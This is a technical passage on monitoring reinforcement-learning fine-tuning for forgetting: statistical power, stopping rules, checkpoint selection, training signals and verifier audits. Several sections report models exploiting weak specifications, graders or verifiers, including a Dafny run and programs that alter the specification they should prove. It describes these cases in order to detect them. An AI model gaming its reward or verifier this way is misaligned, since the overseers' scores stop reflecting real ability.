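Even 4,000 shared items are too few to detect a true one-point drop reliably. The measured drop will average two standard errors, so it will fall below a two-standard-error threshold about half the time. Detecting the drop 80% of the time takes about 7,800 items. A developer can pool the benchmarks in a group to get that many items, but should still check each benchmark separately, since an average can hide a large loss on one of them.

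Random sampling of answers also adds noise, because the same checkpoint may solve an item once and fail it the next time. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), when two models answer the same questions, this noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces it, but answers to the same question should not be treated as independent. If a model answered 500 questions eight times each, and its answers to any given question were either all right or all wrong, the repeated answers would add no information. Treating all 4,000 answers as independent would then make the standard error too small by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones.

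Scoring the starting model twice is a simple way to measure how much two samples from an unchanged model differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a test of this kind and also fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as no change. That limit is needed because failing to detect a loss does not show that there is none. For example, if two checkpoints answer the same 500 items and 10% of the outcomes differ, a measured change of zero has a 95% range of about ±2.8 points, so the model could have lost two points of real accuracy.

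Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (2025) estimates the size of this fluctuation from neighbouring checkpoints in pretraining, and finds that five are enough for a rough estimate on almost all benchmarks. In a long reinforcement-learning run, a steady decline in scores would inflate the estimate, so the developer should subtract any trend first.

None of these calculations shows whether a second run with the same settings would lose the same skill. In *What Broke & Why*, scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of about five points. With that much variation, detecting a five-point difference between two training methods takes about 16 runs of each, and detecting a two-point difference takes about 99. Anyone claiming that a method causes forgetting needs these repeated runs, though a developer can decide whether to stop a particular run without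 them.

### A rule for stopping

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested stopping a run when its evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeping the best checkpoint. They simulated a shared computing platform on which 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the rest, it kept rising.

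| Reason for stopping | Declining runs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two evaluation falls in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Run reaches its halfway point | 100% | 64.5% |

The rule saved 24% of the planned compute with a test after every 5% of the run, but less than 1% with a test after every 30%. Testing every 30% gave too few tests to detect two falls before the run ended.

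The low rate of false alarms depends on healthy runs that keep rising. The score on a distant task may instead stay flat for a whole run. Three noisy scores from equally good checkpoints come out in descending order one time in six. Over 12 such checkpoints, the chance of seeing two falls in a row at least once is about 85%. A usable rule therefore needs a minimum size for the fall as well as a count, for example:

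1. Test the full panel every 100 steps.
2. Raise an alarm if any group is at least two points, and at least two standard errors, below its best earlier score at two tests in a row.
3. Check the outputs for formatting problems and cut-off answers, then score both checkpoints on reserve items.
4. If the fall is still there, return to the earlier checkpoint and either stop or change the training mix.
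5. Stop anyway if the trained task has gained less than one point in 500 steps.

Comparing with the best earlier score can detect a benefit that grew and then shrank, which a comparison with the starting model could miss. It also produces false alarms, because the best score is partly luck. Making many comparisons adds to the false alarms. With 12 checkpoints and four groups, there are 48 comparisons, and if these were independent, at least one would show a false fall of two standard errors about 67% of the time. The reserve items in step 3 guard against both problems.

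The thresholds depend on what the model is for. The developer of a maths tutor might accept a three-point drop in French for a five-point gain in maths, but should decide this before seeing the scores. *What Broke & Why* describes a comparison of four training methods in which one had the best validation accuracy at step 40 and another had the highest training reward within 100 steps, so someone who chose the measure afterwards could have picked either as the winner.

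### Choosing a checkpoint

The checkpoint with the highest score is often one of the best, but luck has often raised its score too. If 12 checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score is on average about 1.6 standard errors too high. Hu and Tang give figures of 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16.

If each checkpoint is tested on a separate set of 500 items and accuracy is near 50%, one standard error is 2.2 points, so the highest score is about 3.6 points too high. If every checkpoint is tested on the same 500 items, they share much of the error, and the shared part doesn't affect which one scores highest. If 10% of outcomes change between any two checkpoints, the remaining error is about one point for each checkpoint, and the highest score is about 1.6 points too high. A fresh set of items gives an unbiased score for the chosen checkpoint.

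Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates scores when language models repeatedly rewrite their own prompts and keep the best-scoring version. When the models used 16 items to choose, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on those items than on 600 others. With 256 items, the gap was one to five points. Testing on 64 fresh items removed the bias on average, but individual estimates were still off by about six points. Hu and Tang did not study reinforcement-learning checkpoints, but picking the checkpoint with the best of several noisy scores causes the same bias.

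Choosing a checkpoint carefully may also gain very little. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared ways to choose a checkpoint in 60 SFT runs on maths. Picking the one with the best accuracy on roughly 300 validation examples beat keeping the last one by 0.01 points, with a 95% range of −0.33 to +0.35. Picking the one with the lowest validation loss was 0.7 points worse than keeping the last.

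Checkpoint selection matters more when a run actually gets worse. For each of three reinforcement-learning runs on machine-learning code, *BuggyMLE* (2026) keeps the checkpoint with the best held-out score at the run's target difficulty. In the run on hard tasks, this was the checkpoint at step 400, before a late collapse.

The score used to choose a checkpoint should not come from the judge that supplied the training reward. *PragReST* (2026) selects checkpoints by the training reward on new questions. This protects against memorisation, but it can favour a checkpoint that has learned to exploit the judge.

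### Cheaper signals

Testing the whole panel at every checkpoint is expensive, and the training software already records several quantities that might give a warning sooner.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Validation reward falls behind training reward | Memorised training problems | A flaw that raises both rewards |
| A second judge's score falls as the reward rises | Over-optimisation of a grader or reward model | Mistakes that both judges make |
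| KL divergence on the training prompts | Unusually fast drift | Which skills the drift affects |
| Entropy | Early loss of exploration | Exploitation of the reward in varied ways |
| Pass@k | Loss of rare solutions | Harm to tasks outside the test |
| Output length and similarity | Padding, stock phrases, cut-off answers | Mistakes in normal-looking text |

None of these can detect harm to another task unless the developer measures it on prompts from that task.

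A gap between training and validation reward is good evidence of memorisation if validation reward is falling. If validation reward is flat, the extra training reward may be useless but harmless, as in the interrupted-training experiment in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. The absence of a gap does not rule out overfitting to the reward. In the first Dafny run in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% while the model exploited weak specifications. The same exploit would have earned reward on held-out problems with equally weak specifications.

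Scoring answers with a second judge has the best experimental support as a test for over-optimisation. In the experiments with gold reward models and stronger graders, the second judge's score fell while the training reward was still rising. A second judge costs more per answer, but a developer can have it score a small sample at each checkpoint. The sample should include prompts from both training and the open-ended group.

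KL divergence on the training prompts is better at distinguishing reinforcement learning from SFT than at ranking checkpoints within a run. Measuring it on the distant tasks would be more useful. The developer could save the starting model's French translations before the run, then check how much less probable each checkpoint makes them. The translations don't need to be graded, and when the divergence is small, the bound from Luo and colleagues limits how much accuracy can change. A large divergence is harder to interpret, since the model may only have changed its wording.

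Entropy can give an earlier warning than the reward. In the runs described in *What Broke & Why*, entropy and the choice of strategy changed first, then KL divergence, and finally reward and evaluation scores. Verma estimates that reward and evaluation scores trailed real changes in ability by 50 to 100 steps, and advises waiting longer than that before stopping a run whose scores have flattened. His estimate comes from a few small-budget projects. He suggests measuring the lag by finding the shift at which the training and evaluation curves correlate best, but this is unreliable when both curves simply rise, because they then correlate well at almost any shift. The ScaleRL experiments on batch size also showed that entropy is a poor guide to final performance.

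Pass@k does not always fall with further training, so a fall is more informative when it happens. In *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026), an ordinary GRPO run of 1,500 steps matched or beat the starting model's pass@k on eight maths, code and logic benchmarks, using 16 to 256 samples. Small changes still need caution, because the rise from 63.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 is a difference of one problem.

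Measuring how similar a model's outputs are to each other can detect changes that accuracy misses. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Output length is a weaker signal, since it looked normal throughout the access-rule experiment.

The training loss is a poor guide to whether a run is going well. Verma reports a 32-billion-parameter maths run in which the loss was zero at 70% of steps, because every rollout in each group had earned the same reward, yet the model kept learning from the other steps. Bajaj describes a bug in TRL, a widely used training library, that made the updates wrong while the loss and reward curves looked normal.

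### The Oracle Performance Gap

A random split into training and test problems can make a narrow skill look general. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how little such a split can reveal. They trained one model on a benchmark's training set and another, called the oracle, directly on its test set, then gave both the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

(oracle's accuracy − ordinary model's accuracy) ÷ oracle's accuracy

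If practising the test problems themselves gives no advantage, the gap is zero. These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.2% |
| DeepScaler (maths) | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.7% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.5% |

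With SFT, the gaps ranged from 5% to 36%. (On HeadQA, the SFT oracles' scores are identical to those of the untrained models, which looks like an error in the table.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that good results on unseen problems are no longer enough to show that a model trained by reinforcement learning has generalised. The gap between the two models shows that the test problems are so similar to the training problems that the split cannot distinguish a broad skill from a narrow one. The gap alone doesn't establish their conclusion, because both models may have learned the same general skill. A right-or-wrong reward contains little information about each problem, so five passes over the test set may be too few to memorise it.

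Their stress tests are more informative. In one, they trained five models, each on a single difficulty level of MATH. All five had similar average accuracy across all levels, between 78.6% and 80.1%. On the hardest level, however, the model trained on it was 9.1 points ahead of the others, compared with 2.6 points on the easiest level. Some of this lead may come from memorisation, because each model was scored on its own level using problems it had trained on.

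In another test, the model was trained on 2,000 problems with similar content and tested on five groups of 80 problems, each less similar to the training data than the last. The table gives the change from the untrained model, in points.

| Model | Closest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

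The farthest group has only 80 problems, so the losses there amount to two or three problems. If 10% of outcomes changed, the standard error would be about 3.5 points, so neither model's loss is convincing alone. The steady decline across five groups in both models is better evidence that the benefit of training shrinks with distance.

A third test changed a mathematical rule in each problem, for example by requiring addition to be done before multiplication. The larger model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the changed ones, and it often applied the usual rule anyway. This is a weakness in the trained model, but the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning caused it.

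A developer can apply the same idea to the panel by sorting its items by difficulty and by distance from the training data. This would reveal a loss limited to the hardest or least familiar items, even if the average had not changed.

### Auditing a verifier as the policy improves

The verifier also needs checking during a long run, and one natural way of checking it gives worse results as the policy improves. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) explains why. Suppose a maths answer must be correct and appear in a box, and one verifier checks only for the box. The developer audits this verifier on the policy's latest outputs by measuring how often it scores a fully successful output above a failed one, counting ties as half.

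A perfect box-checker always scores a success above an unboxed failure. But it ties whenever the failure is a wrong answer in a box. If q is the share of failures that are already in a box, its audit score is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × 0.5 = 1 − q ÷ 2

In an experiment on GSM8K, training raised the policy's success rate from 30% to 65% and q from 0.16 to 0.96. A perfect checker's audit score would fall from 0.92 to 0.52, close to chance, only because the policy had learned to use the box. The learned checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.51, although it could still recognise unboxed answers almost perfectly.

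The audit can even give a worse verifier a higher score. In another of their tasks, a perfect checker for one condition scored 0.515 and an imperfect one scored 0.532, because its scores happened to contain some information about the other condition. Retraining the verifier on the latest outputs can do further harm, since those outputs contain few examples of the failure it needs to recognise. In a test based on heart recordings, such retraining led to more violations of the constraint the verifier was meant to enforce.

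One remedy is to test each verifier on answers that fail the condition it checks, and to keep such answers in any retraining data. A developer could save unboxed answers from early checkpoints for this. The saved answers also help diagnose a drop in the overall audit score, because the score falls too when a policy has really learned to fool the verifier.

Some checks can run on every rollout. Ma and colleagues reject any program that changes the specification or assumes what it is supposed to prove, even if the verifier accepts it. They give such a program a lower reward than an honest partial attempt.

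### Predicting a decline from early checkpoints

Predicting a decline early would save more compute than detecting it afterwards. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests forecasts on 150 public reinforcement-learning runs from more than 20 projects. It divides each method's error by the error from assuming that the latest value will not change, so a ratio below 1 is an improvement. Fitting curves to the early part of a run gave a ratio of 0.80 on one group of 96 runs but 1.26 on the other 54. Methods based on the shapes of other runs had ratios of 1.09 and 1.25 on the 96 runs, but 0.74 and 0.80 on the 54. A developer could not have known in advance which to use. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, had ratios from 0.67 to 0.90 when given 20% to 50% of a run.

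Measurements of the starting model can also help predict the results of reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using SFT and then GRPO. In one set of Llama models, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in accuracy after reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k and the loss on held-out reasoning examples were better predictors. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* likewise finds that base models with higher pass@k have higher pass@k after reinforcement learning.

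These results help predict how well a run will do on the kind of task it trains, but not whether other skills will suffer. Kang and colleagues, for example, used seven benchmarks that all cover maths. A developer could fit a curve to each panel task, but it would have to be a type of curve that can fall. The sigmoid that predicted the second half of the ScaleRL run so well can only level off. There still seems to be no tested way to predict declines on out-of-domain tasks from early checkpoints.

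### False alarms

A sudden drop in score on a distant task often comes from a problem with the test. *What Broke & Why* describes a trained maths model that looked broken when the test allowed only 512 tokens and used a loose rule for finding the answer in its output. With 2,048 tokens and a strict rule, it scored 90.5%, slightly above the untrained model's 89.5%. Another model scored 16.7 points above its starting model with one way of generating answers, but 23.6 points below it when it could reason at length first. Both results may be correct, so the panel should use the settings that users will have.

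Cut-off answers can make a policy look worse at a task when its ability hasn't changed. Suppose a policy gets 70% of its finished answers right, and longer reasoning raises the share of cut-off answers from 2% to 8%. Its score falls from 68.6% to 64.4%, although it is as accurate as before when it has room to finish. The developer should record the share of cut-off and unreadable answers with every score, then retest the failed items with a higher length limit. If users face the original limit, though, they will also get fewer correct answers.

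Validation loss can also be a misleading signal to stop training. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with supervised fine-tuning for 50 epochs on household tasks in a text-based simulation. Validation loss usually bottomed out in the first few epochs and then rose steadily, while success on both familiar and harder tasks could keep improving much later. Success also dropped sharply at some individual checkpoints, so one bad score would have been a poor reason to stop.

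Some real drops also reverse. In the SFT runs on long maths solutions, chat and instruction following got worse before they got better. If the outputs have changed length or format at the same time as the drop, the developer can save the earlier checkpoint and continue training for two or three more tests. This uses more compute, but the developer can return to the earlier model if the skill does not recover.
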